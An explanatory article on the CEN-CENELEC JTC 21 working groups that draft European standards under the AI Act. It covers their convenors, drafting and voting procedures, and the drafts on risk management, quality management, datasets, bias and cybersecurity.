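# Convenors of the CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 working groups on AI standards

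## How the AI Act relies on standards and what a convenor does

The convenors of CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 lead the five working groups that write European technical standards on artificial intelligence. CEN and CENELEC are two private standards organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as AFNOR in France. CENELEC covers electrical engineering, CEN covers most other fields, and JTC 21 is their joint technical committee on AI. Companies can use some of JTC 21's standards to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, which has been in force since 1 August 2024. A convenor chairs a group's meetings, reports on its progress and judges when a draft is ready for national comment. The post carries no vote on the final text, but the convenor has a formal say in when that text leaves the group and in what state.

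CEN and CENELEC founded JTC 21 on 1 June 2021. According to CEN-CENELEC, it has over 300 experts from more than 20 countries. Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body, runs the secretariat, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022). Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), every national member may send one delegation to the committee. The experts draft the standards in working groups (WGs). WG 1, the Strategic Advisory Group, handles strategy and questions that cut across the other groups. WG 2 is Operational Aspects, WG 3 Engineering Aspects, WG 4 Foundational and Societal Aspects, and WG 5 Cybersecurity for AI Systems.

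### Why the AI Act needs standards

Much of the AI Act concerns high-risk AI systems, such as software for recruitment or credit scoring, and AI in products like medical devices and machinery. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the systems themselves, covering risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logging, information for the organisations that use the system, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires the provider to run a quality management system. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

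These articles are general. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, but it sets no figure for a credit-scoring model, for example, and no test for measuring accuracy. Since 1985, EU lawmakers have written the "essential requirements" for products into law and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The Commission described this division of labour in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who had opened an inquiry into the AI standards in September 2025.

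A harmonised standard gains its legal effect when the Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, a step called citation. Before citation, the standard is good-practice guidance with no special legal status. Afterwards, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, which is known as the presumption of conformity. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, describes this presumption as rebuttable. It shifts the burden of proof in the provider's favour, but it is not an approval, and authorities can still ask questions.

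Providers do not have to use the standards. CEN-CENELEC (2021) called harmonised standards "voluntary by nature" in answer to a webinar question about construction products, a field where the Commission does treat cited standards as mandatory. An AI provider can meet the Act by other means, but without the presumption of conformity it has to show that its own solution complies. That could be a lot of work, especially for a small company, so cited standards may well become the default in practice.

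EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 to postpone the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that they did this partly so that companies would have the standards first. But lawmakers dropped the idea of tying the dates to the standards' readiness, according to *Next stop on the digital omnibus* by the law firm Paul Weiss. Providers will therefore face the obligations on those dates even if the draft standards run late again.

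### What the Commission requested

The current request is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). It replaced a request of 22 May 2023, which the Commission had issued while the AI Act was still a proposal. The scope stayed the same. The Commission aligned the text with the final Act and set a new deadline, because CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays in September 2024. That deadline, 31 August 2025, was only ten weeks away, and JTC 21 missed it. The request expires on 28 February 2027. It covers ten areas:

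| Requested area | Article of the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 |
| Governance and quality of datasets | 10 |
| Record keeping through logging | 12 |
| Transparency and information for deployers | 13 |
| Human oversight | 14 |
| Accuracy | 15(3) |
| Robustness | 15(4) |
| Cybersecurity | 15(5) |
| Quality management, including monitoring after sale | 17 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 |

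Technical documentation, the subject of Article 11, has no standard of its own. The Commission told CEN and CENELEC to cover it in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management.

The Commission also set conditions for writing the standards. Where applicable, they have to include testing methods and objectively verifiable criteria. Each standard's Annex Z has to match the standard's clauses to the articles of the Act and list any relevant requirements the standard leaves out. Drafters may build on ISO or IEC international standards only where these are compatible with the Act's purpose and definitions. "Risk", for instance, has to mean the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. "Accuracy" has to mean a system's capability to perform its intended task, of which statistical accuracy is only one possible measure. The Commission can therefore have grounds to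 reject a technically sound draft if the group borrowed its concepts from elsewhere.

### From request to citation

The Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC, where each national member has one delegate, decide whether to accept or decline a request. They accepted the 2023 request, and JTC 21 began to turn it into individual projects. Under the current procedure, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Understanding the CEN Standardization process* (2026), a joint committee approves a new project in an eight-week ballot, and at least five national members must commit to taking part. The committee then gives the project to a working group, with a scope and a timetable.

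Experts in the working group write successive working drafts. National standards bodies appoint most of them, and organisations with observer status, including the Commission, can appoint others. All act in a personal capacity rather than for their country. Once the convenor considers the draft ready, it goes to the committee, where the chair, in consultation with the secretary, decides whether to submit it to a vote. The decision rests on consensus, which CEN-CENELEC's training material explains as the absence of sustained opposition on key issues from the interests concerned. Unanimity is the aim but is not required, and if consensus is impossible, the committee's national members can decide by majority.

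In the next stage, Enquiry, the two organisations' central office has five weeks to edit the draft, which now carries the prefix prEN. National standards bodies then have eight weeks to prepare translations and another 12 weeks to collect public comments and vote, so voting closes 25 weeks after submission. The committee then decides what to do about each comment. It can delegate that work to the working group but remains responsible for the result.

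If the vote is positive and the committee makes no technical changes, it may skip the Formal Vote and publish. According to the training material, a harmonised standard also needs a positive compliance assessment to skip this ballot. Otherwise the final text goes to the eight-week Formal Vote, in which national bodies cannot attach conditions to their votes. After a positive result, the committee can correct only obvious editorial errors, unless a Technical Board approves an exceptional technical fix.

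When CEN leads a project, a draft passes if at least 55% of the votes cast are in favour and the countries voting in favour have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. Eleven yes votes out of twenty could therefore fail if they came mostly from small countries. For standards that the Commission has requested, votes are also counted separately among the members that CEN calls "Blue-type". Under CEN's *Voting policy*, the Blue-type result prevails if the two counts disagree.

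A European standard (EN) creates the presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited it. The Commission first checks that the text meets the Act and its standardisation request. It often uses outside consultants, but told the Ombudsman that for the AI Act it would rely on its own staff, mainly in its AI Office. They work from a checklist. Among other things, a standard's requirements should be consistent with EU law, leave no room for arbitrary choices, rest on reproducible tests, and concern the product rather than the company's competence. The European Parliament and member states can object after the citation, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw it.

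JTC 21's business plan put the usual time for a European standard at three to five years. In October 2025 the Technical Boards introduced an exceptional, faster procedure for the delayed AI standards. EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the process, and its citation took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

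### The convenor's post

The committee's members, the national standards bodies, nominate convenors, and the committee appoints them for up to six years. It can extend the term by up to three years at a time. CEN asks for a curriculum vitae and an indication of commitment with each nomination. Before the committee can appoint a convenor, a national standards body must also commit staff to support the group. Any CEN member can provide this support, but the condition probably reduces the number of candidates, since someone whose own national body has no staff to spare must find another that does.

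The convenor calls and chairs the meetings, circulates documents, briefs the experts on the rules and reports progress and problems to the committee. Before accepting the task, the convenor evaluates whether the group has a suitable balance of expertise to finish on time. At least one interim draft must go to the committee's secretary. The most important duty comes when drafting ends and the convenor, in CEN's words, "judges the state of readiness of draft standards for Enquiry". This judgment covers the quality of the technical content and the level of consensus in the group.

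A convenor cannot adopt a standard. The national standards bodies vote on it, and they may reject a draft that their own experts helped to write. A convenor also cannot widen the scope, which the committee sets, or force a draft into Enquiry against the judgement of the committee's chair.

A project leader drafts a particular standard and revises it in light of the working group's discussions. A group working on several standards can have several project leaders but has only one convenor. The convenor may also do the drafting, because CEN's *Project Leader* provides for a project leader only where the convenor does not take on that work. The Technical Boards appoint a chair, nominated by the committee's secretariat, to guide the whole committee. A working group's secretary comes from the staff of a national standards body and helps the convenor run the group. The committee has a separate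 secretary, who manages its timetables and procedures.

A chair must be strictly impartial and set aside any national point of view. The clause on working groups in CEN-CENELEC's regulations contains no such requirement for convenors and only makes them responsible for the "proper conduct of the work". This does not mean that convenors may be partisan, but the written safeguard is weaker for them, even though they are the first to decide whether a group agrees.

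### An imaginary draft

Suppose a JTC 21 working group has to write a standard on logging, the automatic record-keeping that Article 12 requires of high-risk systems. The committee's instructions do not make clear whether the standard should also cover how long providers store the logs. The convenor is responsible for asking the committee, because a wrong guess may lead the group to spend months on text outside its scope.

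The group then splits over what to record. Experts from software companies want a short list of events, while consumer and trade union experts want every output that affects a person. After several meetings, most of the group accepts a compromise, but two experts still object. The convenor has to judge whether this is sustained opposition on a key issue or a minority whose objections have been heard, because CEN's profile of the post gives no number or formula for deciding.

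Releasing the draft starts the 25-week Enquiry. The two objectors have no national vote, but their standards bodies may share their view, and the draft fails if enough other bodies do too. The committee can then hold a second and final Enquiry on the same terms, which takes about another half-year, not counting the time needed to deal with the comments. If that also shows a lack of consensus, the committee has to consider dropping the project or publishing the text as a lesser kind of document. Holding the draft back for three more months of talks might avoid all this, or it might change nobody's mind and use up time that providers need before the legal deadline. Neither choice is obviously right. The chair makes the next decision, relying partly on the convenor's account of the group.

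The compromise might pass Enquiry but require logs "at a suitable level of detail". National bodies might accept that wording because each can read it in its own way. The Commission could refuse to cite the standard for the same reason, since its checklist rules out arbitrary choices. Commission staff attend the groups' meetings as observers and can warn of such problems early, but they do not draft. The group is much more likely to fix the phrase before Enquiry, when it is still easy to change, if its convenor treats the warning as a reason to hold the draft.

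## Who has led the five working groups since 2021

The most complete public list of the groups' leaders is a slide in *European AI standardization and the AI Act* (Hilding and Fischer, 2024). Both worked for Danish Standards, and Hilding was JTC 21's secretary. Their slide of 2 May 2024 lists two names each under WG 1, WG 2 and WG 3, one under WG 4 and none under WG 5, which it marks as new. It gives no job titles, but other sources confirm that the first person listed under each of WG 1, WG 2 and WG 3 was the convenor.

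The evidence since then is patchy. JTC 21's ongoing projects are confidential, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In May 2025 a complainant asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and WG 2's minutes, according to the European Ombudsman. Most public information comes from the convenors' own slides and from StandICT.eu, a project that gives grants to standards experts and whose profiles are often undated.

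| Group | Convenor | Latest dated listing | Main AI Act projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| WG 1, Strategic Advisory Group | Patrick Bezombes (France) | May 2024 | Overview report (prCEN/CLC/TR 18347) |
| WG 2, Operational Aspects | Emilia Tantar (Luxembourg) | May 2024 | Quality management (EN 18286), risk management (prEN 18228), conformity assessment (prEN 18285) |
| WG 3, Engineering Aspects | James Davenport (UK) | September 2025 | Datasets (prEN 18284), bias (prEN 18283), computer vision (prEN 18281) |
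| WG 4, Foundational and Societal Aspects | Laurence Devillers (France), probably | May 2024 | Trustworthiness framework (prEN 18229) |
| WG 5, Cybersecurity | Unconfirmed | None | Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) |

The work is unevenly divided. A September 2025 presentation in the files of the Council of the EU lists five main standards for the AI Act, on trustworthiness, risk, quality management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. WG 2 is responsible for three of them. WG 3's drafts supplement the main standards on narrower subjects, and WG 1 writes no requirements.

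It is not clear what posts Francisco Medeiros of Belgium (WG 1), Ansgar Koene of the UK (WG 2) and Anders Kofod-Petersen of Denmark (WG 3), the second person in each pair, held. They may plausibly have been deputy convenors. Medeiros is unlikely to have been his group's secretary, because Hilding and Fischer showed only the Danish, British and French standards bodies as running secretariats. This doesn't rule out Koene or Kofod-Petersen, who came from two of those countries. Kofod-Petersen also headed the Danish delegation at JTC 21's plenary meeting in Dublin in February 2024, according to ETUC's newsletter of May 2024.

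### WG 1: keeping the standards consistent

WG 1 advises JTC 21, and its formal task is to help the committee find ways for European standards to support a trustworthy digital single market in AI, according to StandICT.eu's *CEN/CENELEC JTC 21 Artificial Intelligence WG1 Strategic Advisory Group*. CEN-CENELEC's *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request* (2024) shows that Patrick Bezombes was both WG 1's convenor and JTC 21's vice-chair in February 2024. Hilding and Fischer listed him in both roles three months later.

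WG 1's first large job was the "architecture of standards", a plan for how CEN and CENELEC would answer the Commission's request. By May 2024 the national standards bodies had voted on the plan, and WG 1 was working through their comments. According to ETUC's February 2025 newsletter, WG 1 also prepared the two organisations' reply to the Commission's amended request and insisted on enough time to write the standards.

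A second document on the architecture is meant for companies. According to *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, from the German standards body DIN, work on this technical report began on 17 October 2025. It explains how the harmonised standards relate to each other and to the Act, and sets out the key terms. It contains no requirements, and following it brings no presumption of conformity.

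The report is useful mainly because the standards are late. A company can learn from it roughly what the standards will require, for instance in documentation or monitoring, and start preparing. BSI, the British standards body, warns that the report's content is "indicative and subject to change" while the standards are unfinished, so anyone who builds a compliance system around it may have to redo some of the work. In December 2025 ETUC expected the report to reach Enquiry early in 2026. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, still listed it among the drafts in July.

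WG 1 also hosts the Technical Coherence Forum, which looks for gaps, overlaps and contradictions between the drafts. These are a real risk because the drafts rely heavily on one another. For example, WG 3's draft on datasets refers to WG 5's cybersecurity draft for how to handle poisoned data, meaning data an attacker has tampered with. If the cybersecurity draft covered only attacks on finished systems, a provider would find no answer in either draft. In early 2025 the forum worked mainly on common definitions. By December it was also comparing the wording of provisions across projects and using specific examples to check how provisions in different drafts connect.

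The Inclusiveness Task Group tries to widen participation beyond the large companies and professional standards writers who can most easily afford it. It can make the work easier to follow, though it doesn't choose the experts. It publishes the newsletter that ETUC runs, and in December 2024 it issued a welcome package explaining the procedures and jargon to new members. It also surveyed JTC 21's participants on their country, gender, interests, experience, available time and familiarity with the AI Act and fundamental rights, and made proposals based on the answers.

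### WG 2: three of the five main standards

Emilia Tantar had been WG 2's convenor since June 2021, the month JTC 21 began, according to *A journey in standardisation from an SME R&D lens* (Tantar, 2023). Hilding and Fischer still listed her first under WG 2 in May 2024. If she was appointed for the maximum of six years, her term could run until June 2027 without an extension.

Tantar co-founded Black Swan LUX, a small AI company that grew out of the University of Luxembourg in 2015 and develops anomaly-detection software. She had also led AI work at PwC Luxembourg and served as chief data and AI officer at INCERT, according to a biography for the data protection conference CPDP. She headed Luxembourg's delegation in AI standardisation, and from 2022 she represented Small Business Standards, an association for small and medium-sized enterprises. A later but undated profile on StandICT.eu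 lists her at the Luxembourg House of Cybersecurity and describes her as "convenor" without naming a group.

Her public statements are mostly about cost. In 2023 she said that one of her company's aims was to reduce its own expenses by creating a conformity assessment with clear specifications. In the StandICT.eu profile she argues that one coordinated set of standards would save small companies from paying for several overlapping compliance tools. Her company also had a more direct interest, since Tantar (2023) suggested in *Our AI SME journey, as Uni.lu spin-off* that its anomaly detection software and simulated data could serve as a test bed for conformity assessment. She said this openly, and JTC 21 takes many of its experts from businesses that the standards will affect. Still, the interest seems relevant when the same person judges whether a group has reached consensus on conformity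 assessment.

In 2020 and 2021 she convened a group on conformity assessment within the CEN-CENELEC focus group on AI, JTC 21's predecessor. From June 2022 she edited the technical report CEN/CLC/TR 17894, which JTC 21 published in December 2024. The report reviews existing ways to assess products, services, processes, management systems and organisations, and considers where AI makes assessment harder.

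The standard that followed, **prEN 18285**, is meant to provide a framework for the Article 43 assessments, in which the provider or an outside body checks that a high-risk system meets the Act before it goes on the market. WG 2 proposed the project in spring 2024. Tantar, the convenor, describes herself in her StandICT.eu profiles as leading the standard's delivery, so she is apparently also the project leader. ETUC reported in December 2025 that the editorial team had restarted and hoped to reach Enquiry by February 2026, but the text was still a draft in July 2026.

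The names of other project leaders are harder to find. Renaud di Francesco chaired the WG 2 task group on the risk management standard until his sudden death at the very end of 2024. An issue of ETUC's newsletter praised his skill at finding compromises but did not name a successor.

StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, a page about the quality management standard EN 18286, lists Christian Grafenauer, from Germany, as "convenor". StandICT.eu doesn't explain the label, but it most likely refers to leading the work on EN 18286, perhaps through a task group like di Francesco's. It is weak evidence that he took over WG 2, because the page concerns a single standard and StandICT.eu's *Funded Fellow* list gives him no role, although it marks several other people as convenors.

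WG 2 also handles the European adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems and ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management, according to iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21/WG 2*. In 2026 the group planned to return to a catalogue of AI risks, which it had set aside to finish the risk management standard sooner.

### WG 3: data, bias and measurement

James Davenport of the University of Bath has the clearest public record of any convenor. He identified himself as WG 3 convenor in talks on 27 June and 20 September 2025, and put his slides online. According to StandICT.eu's *James Davenport*, he was also JTC 21's liaison officer to SC 42, the international committee on AI standards, and helped manage the boundary between WG 3 and WG 4. He writes there that he has worked closely with a small software company and always asks how a standard would affect it. He also says that one of his editors is the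 chief technology officer of an Austrian SME, but does not name the editor or the standard.

Davenport thinks standards are more usable than the Act because practitioners write them, but he has acknowledged that some are hard to write. In *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act*, a talk he labelled as his personal views, Davenport (2025) used a cancer that affects 1% of people to show the problem with "accuracy". A test that always answers "no cancer" is wrong 1% of the time. A test that catches every case but raises a false alarm for 2% of healthy people is wrong 1.98% of the time (2% of the 99% who are healthy). The first test is more accurate but useless, because it never detects the cancer.

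This is why the Commission's definition of accuracy refers to a system's task. Much of the division of work between WG 3 and WG 4 also follows from this definition. Under the plan Davenport described in September 2025, a general standard would repeat the definition, and more specialised standards would identify the tasks and how to measure performance on each.

prEN 18281 specifies how to evaluate the quality of a computer vision system's results, with guidance on choosing, carrying out and interpreting evaluation methods. A companion document, prEN 18288, lists computer vision tasks, including the analysis and generation of images and video. Working drafts of both were out for consultation until 17 December 2025. WG 3 develops the equivalent standards for language, ISO/IEC 23281 and 23282, jointly with the international committee.

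Choosing a metric is often easier than deciding how to test with it. Davenport gave the example of software that identifies a text's language. The metrics already exist, but someone has to decide how many samples to test and how long they should be. He can tell English from French with five words, but needs far more to tell American from British English. The samples should also all be real human sentences that the system has not seen in training. He called this an unknown area and asked for ideas. Providers may also tune a system to a test they know in advance, which he compared to "Dieselgate", in which manufacturers programmed cars to recognise emissions tests.

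**prEN 18284**, on datasets, supports Article 10 of the Act. It covers how to design, collect, prepare and manage data, with metrics for qualities such as representativeness and completeness. The version of 25 June 2025 follows a dataset from planning to retirement, according to an outline presented two days later in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025). It also has a chapter on use, under which test data should be independent in meaning from the training data, presumably so that a reworded training example doesn't count as a fresh test.

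**prEN 18283** defines concepts and measures of bias and sets requirements for assessing and treating it. After a chapter of examples, the June 2025 version covers managing bias, measuring it, reducing it in raw data and in the labels people add to data, and limiting the harm from any that remains. Its scope includes bias that is unwanted "according to their specification", meaning the provider's and deployer's specification of the system. That wording may be contentious because it lets the companies involved partly decide what counts as bias.

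WG 3 deliberately left out Article 10(5), which lets providers process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Davenport said this was because the paragraph is a conditional permission, not a requirement, and because the committee lacked both earlier work to build on and members who knew how to standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary". Providers who want to use this permission will therefore get little help from the standards, even though it is often difficult to test for ethnic bias without data on ethnicity.

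Davenport also asked his audience for help with measures of bias and with dataset governance, and invited people to seek nomination to WG 3. His appeal fits the Commission's statement to JTC 21's plenary in November 2025 that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise.

Sources disagree about how far the dataset draft had got by then. According to CEN-CENELEC's annual report for 2025, it entered Enquiry in November. A month later, ETUC's newsletter described it as work in progress, with a working draft due around the turn of the year and more contributions needed. The newsletter is probably right, because it describes each project's stage in detail and calls EN 18286 the first of the requested standards to reach Enquiry. Both the dataset and bias standards were still drafts in July 2026.

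WG 3 also works with SC 42 on logging (ISO/IEC 24970) and on testing the robustness of neural networks (ISO/IEC 24029-3). WG 4's trustworthiness framework also covers logging, which is one reason the boundary between the two working groups needed managing.

### WG 4: trustworthiness and ethics

Laurence Devillers of France was very likely the convenor of WG 4 in May 2024. She was the only person Hilding and Fischer listed under it that month, and the first name they listed for each of the other groups was the convenor's.

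Enrico Panai may have succeeded her. StandICT.eu's *Funded Fellow* list marks him as a convenor from France but gives no date or group. StandICT.eu supports experts in many areas of standardisation, so the label alone doesn't show that he did. The same list marks Piercosma Bisconti Lucidi, from Italy, as a "chair", also without naming the group.

The group's main AI Act project is the trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229. By July 2026 the framework had separate parts on logging, transparency and human oversight. The rest of WG 4's programme is broader than the Commission's request. It includes EN 18274, published in 2026, on the competence professional AI ethicists should have. It also covers the environmental impact of AI, ethics training in organisations and tools for handling ethical issues.

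WG 4 is also preparing a technical report on assessing AI's impact on fundamental rights. When the project started in 2024, its stated aim was to help develop standards that protect these rights without standardising the rights themselves. The distinction is sensible but may be hard to maintain, because a standard for assessing discrimination, for example, will influence which cases a provider notices.

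### WG 5: a late start on cybersecurity

WG 5 was the last group to form. CEN-CENELEC's slides of February 2024 already listed it as "Joint standardization on Cybersecurity for AI systems", but Hilding and Fischer named no convenor for it in May. ETUC's newsletter that month mentioned the group only "for the record". Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug may have become its convenor, but this is unconfirmed.

The word "joint" reflects how JTC 21 hoped to make up time. In February 2024 it wanted to write its standards in only two years, partly by bringing in experts from other committees, such as JTC 13, which handles cybersecurity and data protection at CEN-CENELEC. According to slides by JTC 21's chair, Hallensleben (2025), by May 2025 WG 5 was also working with ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

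JTC 21 could bring in outside experts more easily than it could reuse existing standards. JTC 13's work relates to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Davenport pointed out in June 2025 that the AI Act applies to some systems that the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover. He also wrote in his StandICT.eu profile that no existing standard addressed the cybersecurity of AI systems. An international standard, ISO/IEC 27090, was still in development, and he was contributing to it.

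WG 5 therefore had to write much of **prEN 18282** from scratch. The draft sets cybersecurity specifications for AI systems in support of Article 15(5), which requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts to alter their behaviour or outputs, including AI-specific attacks such as tampering with training data. JTC 21 launched a committee ballot on a first draft in January 2025. The Commission later reviewed the text and listed the improvements needed for it to give a presumption of conformity. By December, the drafting team was comprehensively rewriting it. The team aimed to finish the new version before Christmas and deal with comments by the end of January 2026, but the standard was still unpublished in July.

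## Drafting the risk, quality and trustworthiness standards, to September 2025

WG 2's standards on risk management and quality management and WG 4's trustworthiness framework cover seven of the ten areas in the Commission's request. All three were unfinished in September 2025, five months after the original deadline. Much of the argument about them concerned the word "risk", which has a different meaning in the AI Act than in the existing international standards.

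### Risk management: prEN 18228

Article 9 requires providers to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life. prEN 18228 sets out a procedure for doing this. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* contains the fullest public text of the standard, a sample of the 71-page draft of May 2026.

The method comes from product safety. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. JTC 21 took these definitions from an older ISO/IEC safety guide but widened "harm" to include interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property or the environment counts as harm only when it can affect people's health or rights.

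The provider first describes the system's intended purpose and the misuse it can reasonably foresee. For software that ranks job applicants, foreseeable misuse might be a recruiter who rejects everyone below a certain rank without reading their applications. The provider then looks for hazards and works out how each could lead to harm. If the training data come mostly from people with unbroken careers, the software may mark down parents returning from leave. The provider estimates how likely and how severe this harm is and compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk. The draft does not require the severity estimate to be a number.

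If the risk is too high, Article 9 requires the provider to control it in a set order. The European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), the slides of a webinar on 30 May 2024, presents this order. The provider first removes or reduces the risk through design, as far as technically feasible. It then adds protective measures against the remaining risk, and finally gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. For example, a provider that could fix the ranking software by retraining it could not just warn recruiters about career breaks.

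Testing must take place before the system goes on the market and use metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider chose beforehand. The provider then evaluates the residual risk (the risk left after the controls), both for individual risks and for the system as a whole, since several tolerable risks can add up to an intolerable one. Once the system is in use, the provider collects and reviews information about it and acts on any new problems.

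Rather than specifying which risks are acceptable, the draft requires the provider to set "objective criteria" and describes a process for doing so, starting with a policy from the provider's management. It defines acceptable risk by reference to society's current values and recommends consulting the people affected or organisations that represent them. Two providers of similar hiring software could still follow the standard and set different limits. If men and women were wrongly rejected at different rates, one provider might accept a gap of two percentage points and the other a gap of five.

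This freedom is reasonable because no single limit would suit both hiring software and medical devices. But it fits awkwardly with the Commission's rule that a harmonised standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices. Whether the standard meets that rule depends largely on how firmly the process constrains the provider's criteria. WG 2 seems to have recognised the difficulty early. According to ETUC, it set up a separate group on risk acceptability in 2024, alongside groups on terminology and on existing risk management frameworks.

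### Whether ISO/IEC standards could do the job

JTC 21 could build on two standards that ISO and IEC published in 2023. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks. Early in 2024 JTC 21 listed the European adoption of both as in process. Adoption alone does not produce the presumption of conformity, so the law firm DLA Piper (2024) was too quick to conclude that January that ISO/IEC 42001, which it expected CEN and CENELEC to adopt, would "therefore" become a harmonised standard.

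Companies had sensible reasons to want the ISO/IEC standards to count. A firm selling in Europe, Asia and America could run one management system and pay for one set of audits. The texts were also finished, while European replacements would take years. JTC 21 preferred international work where possible, to limit divergence and save time, according to its project dashboard, published through ETUC's newsletter in September 2024. The Commission accepted this "international first" principle, but a Commission official's slides, published by Standards Norway, limit it to international standards that share the Act's objectives and cover the same types of risk.

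At the May 2024 webinar, the Commission argued that the two standards did not meet this condition. Tatjana Evas, one of its officials, contrasted the Act's definition of risk with another common one, "the effect of uncertainty on an expected result", which covers any deviation from what an organisation expects, good or bad. Josep Soler Garrido of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, added that the ISO/IEC standards focused on organisations more than products, left gaps in technical coverage and relied heavily on guidance. The reliance on guidance is a particular problem for ISO/IEC 23894, because an authority cannot check compliance with a document that only gives advice.

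The two ideas of risk can lead to very different decisions. Suppose a software company's hiring tool screens 10,000 applications for 100 jobs and wrongly rejects 60 qualified people because of their age. The employer still fills every job with good candidates and renews its contract. The risk to the software company's objectives is modest, since it might face a lawsuit or bad publicity but could buy insurance or decide that the profits justify the risk. Under the AI Act, the discrimination against the 60 applicants is itself the harm, and insurance doesn't reduce its likelihood or severity. The two approaches would largely agree if the company made fair treatment one of its objectives, but the Act does not leave that choice to the company.

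Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, raised a different objection in questions to the European Commission. It pointed out that small companies, academics and civil society had less representation in ISO than in JTC 21. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission agreed that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable because it dealt with organisational risk, but it did not reject international standards in general. It said that some might suit the Act, partly because many European experts had helped to write them, and that it would assess each one before citing it. That assessment can catch a wrong definition of risk, but it is less useful against the group's concern, because a standard can match the Act and still settle every open question in the way large companies prefer.

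By September 2024, JTC 21 had declined to develop the risk management and trustworthiness standards jointly with ISO/IEC, citing the "specificities of the European context", as ETUC reported. It had also approved its own projects on quality management and conformity assessment. It continued to work with the international committee on logging and language processing, where their aims were closer.

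The European Commission later ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 because of its concept of risk and the purpose of its management system, as it told the Ombudsman. JTC 21's members did accept a proposal in 2025 to adopt it as an ordinary European standard, with 21 votes in favour, none against and five abstentions, according to ETUC. ISO/IEC 23894 had received that status in February 2024, as Genorma's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) records. Ordinary status gives no presumption of conformity with the Act, but companies can use both standards to organise their work.

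### Quality management: EN 18286

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft of October 2025, defines quality as compliance with all the requirements that the AI Act places on providers. This is narrower and stricter than the everyday business meaning, in which a quality management system helps a company make products that satisfy its customers. Under the draft's definition, a hiring tool that recruiters love but that discriminates against applicants would be a quality failure. Adam Leon Smith, listed as the standard's editor in JTC 21's 2024 dashboard, says in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the definition surprises many people unfamiliar with regulatory quality systems.

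Article 17 requires written policies, procedures and instructions on a long list of subjects. The headings of the October 2025 draft follow that list quite closely:

| What Article 17 requires | Where the draft covers it |
|---|---|
| Strategy for complying with the Act | Identifying legal requirements; compliance strategy |
| Design control, testing and validation | Inception, design and development; verification and validation |
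| Data management | Data management |
| Risk management | Actions to address risks |
| Monitoring after sale and incident reporting | Post-market monitoring; reporting serious incidents |
| Communication with authorities and others | Communication |
| Documentation and records | Documented information; product documentation |
| Resources, including security of supply | Resources; supply chain |
| Responsibilities of managers and staff | Roles, responsibility and authorities |

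The quality system connects the provider's other duties. If the seller of a hiring tool wants to retrain it on new data, the quality system should determine who approves the change, which tests to repeat, what to record and whether the change is large enough to require a new conformity assessment. The risk management standard covers how to judge any new danger to applicants. The draft quality standard also has a clause on environmental sustainability, which is not on Article 17's list.

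Providers that already have a quality management system do not need to build a second one. Manufacturers of medical devices, for example, commonly follow ISO 13485 and can add the AI requirements to their existing procedures. The draft also has annexes that match its clauses to ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, and to ISO/IEC 42001, so a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 system can reuse some of its work.

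But the draft cannot reuse ISO/IEC 42001's approach to controls, the specific safeguards an organisation puts in place. Smith notes that ISO/IEC 42001 lets organisations select from a list of controls, and that a standard for the AI Act may not allow such arbitrary choice. The draft takes the provider's size into account, as Article 17 requires. It sets no separate rules for small companies, though Smith writes that the drafters tried to avoid requirements that would be unsuitable for them.

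The standard's scope changed slightly before publication. In September 2025 ETUC described it as a standard for defining, implementing, maintaining and improving a quality management system in organisations that provide high-risk AI. The scope of the 2026 text, as given by StandICT.eu, omits improvement and covers organisations that provide any kind of AI system, though it is still primarily intended for those with high-risk systems. A provider of lower-risk software could therefore use it voluntarily.

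### The trustworthiness framework: prEN 18229

WG 4 began with a single document for five of the requested areas: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. It was meant to be the "entry point" to more detailed standards, such as WG 3's on computer vision, according to StandICT's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024).

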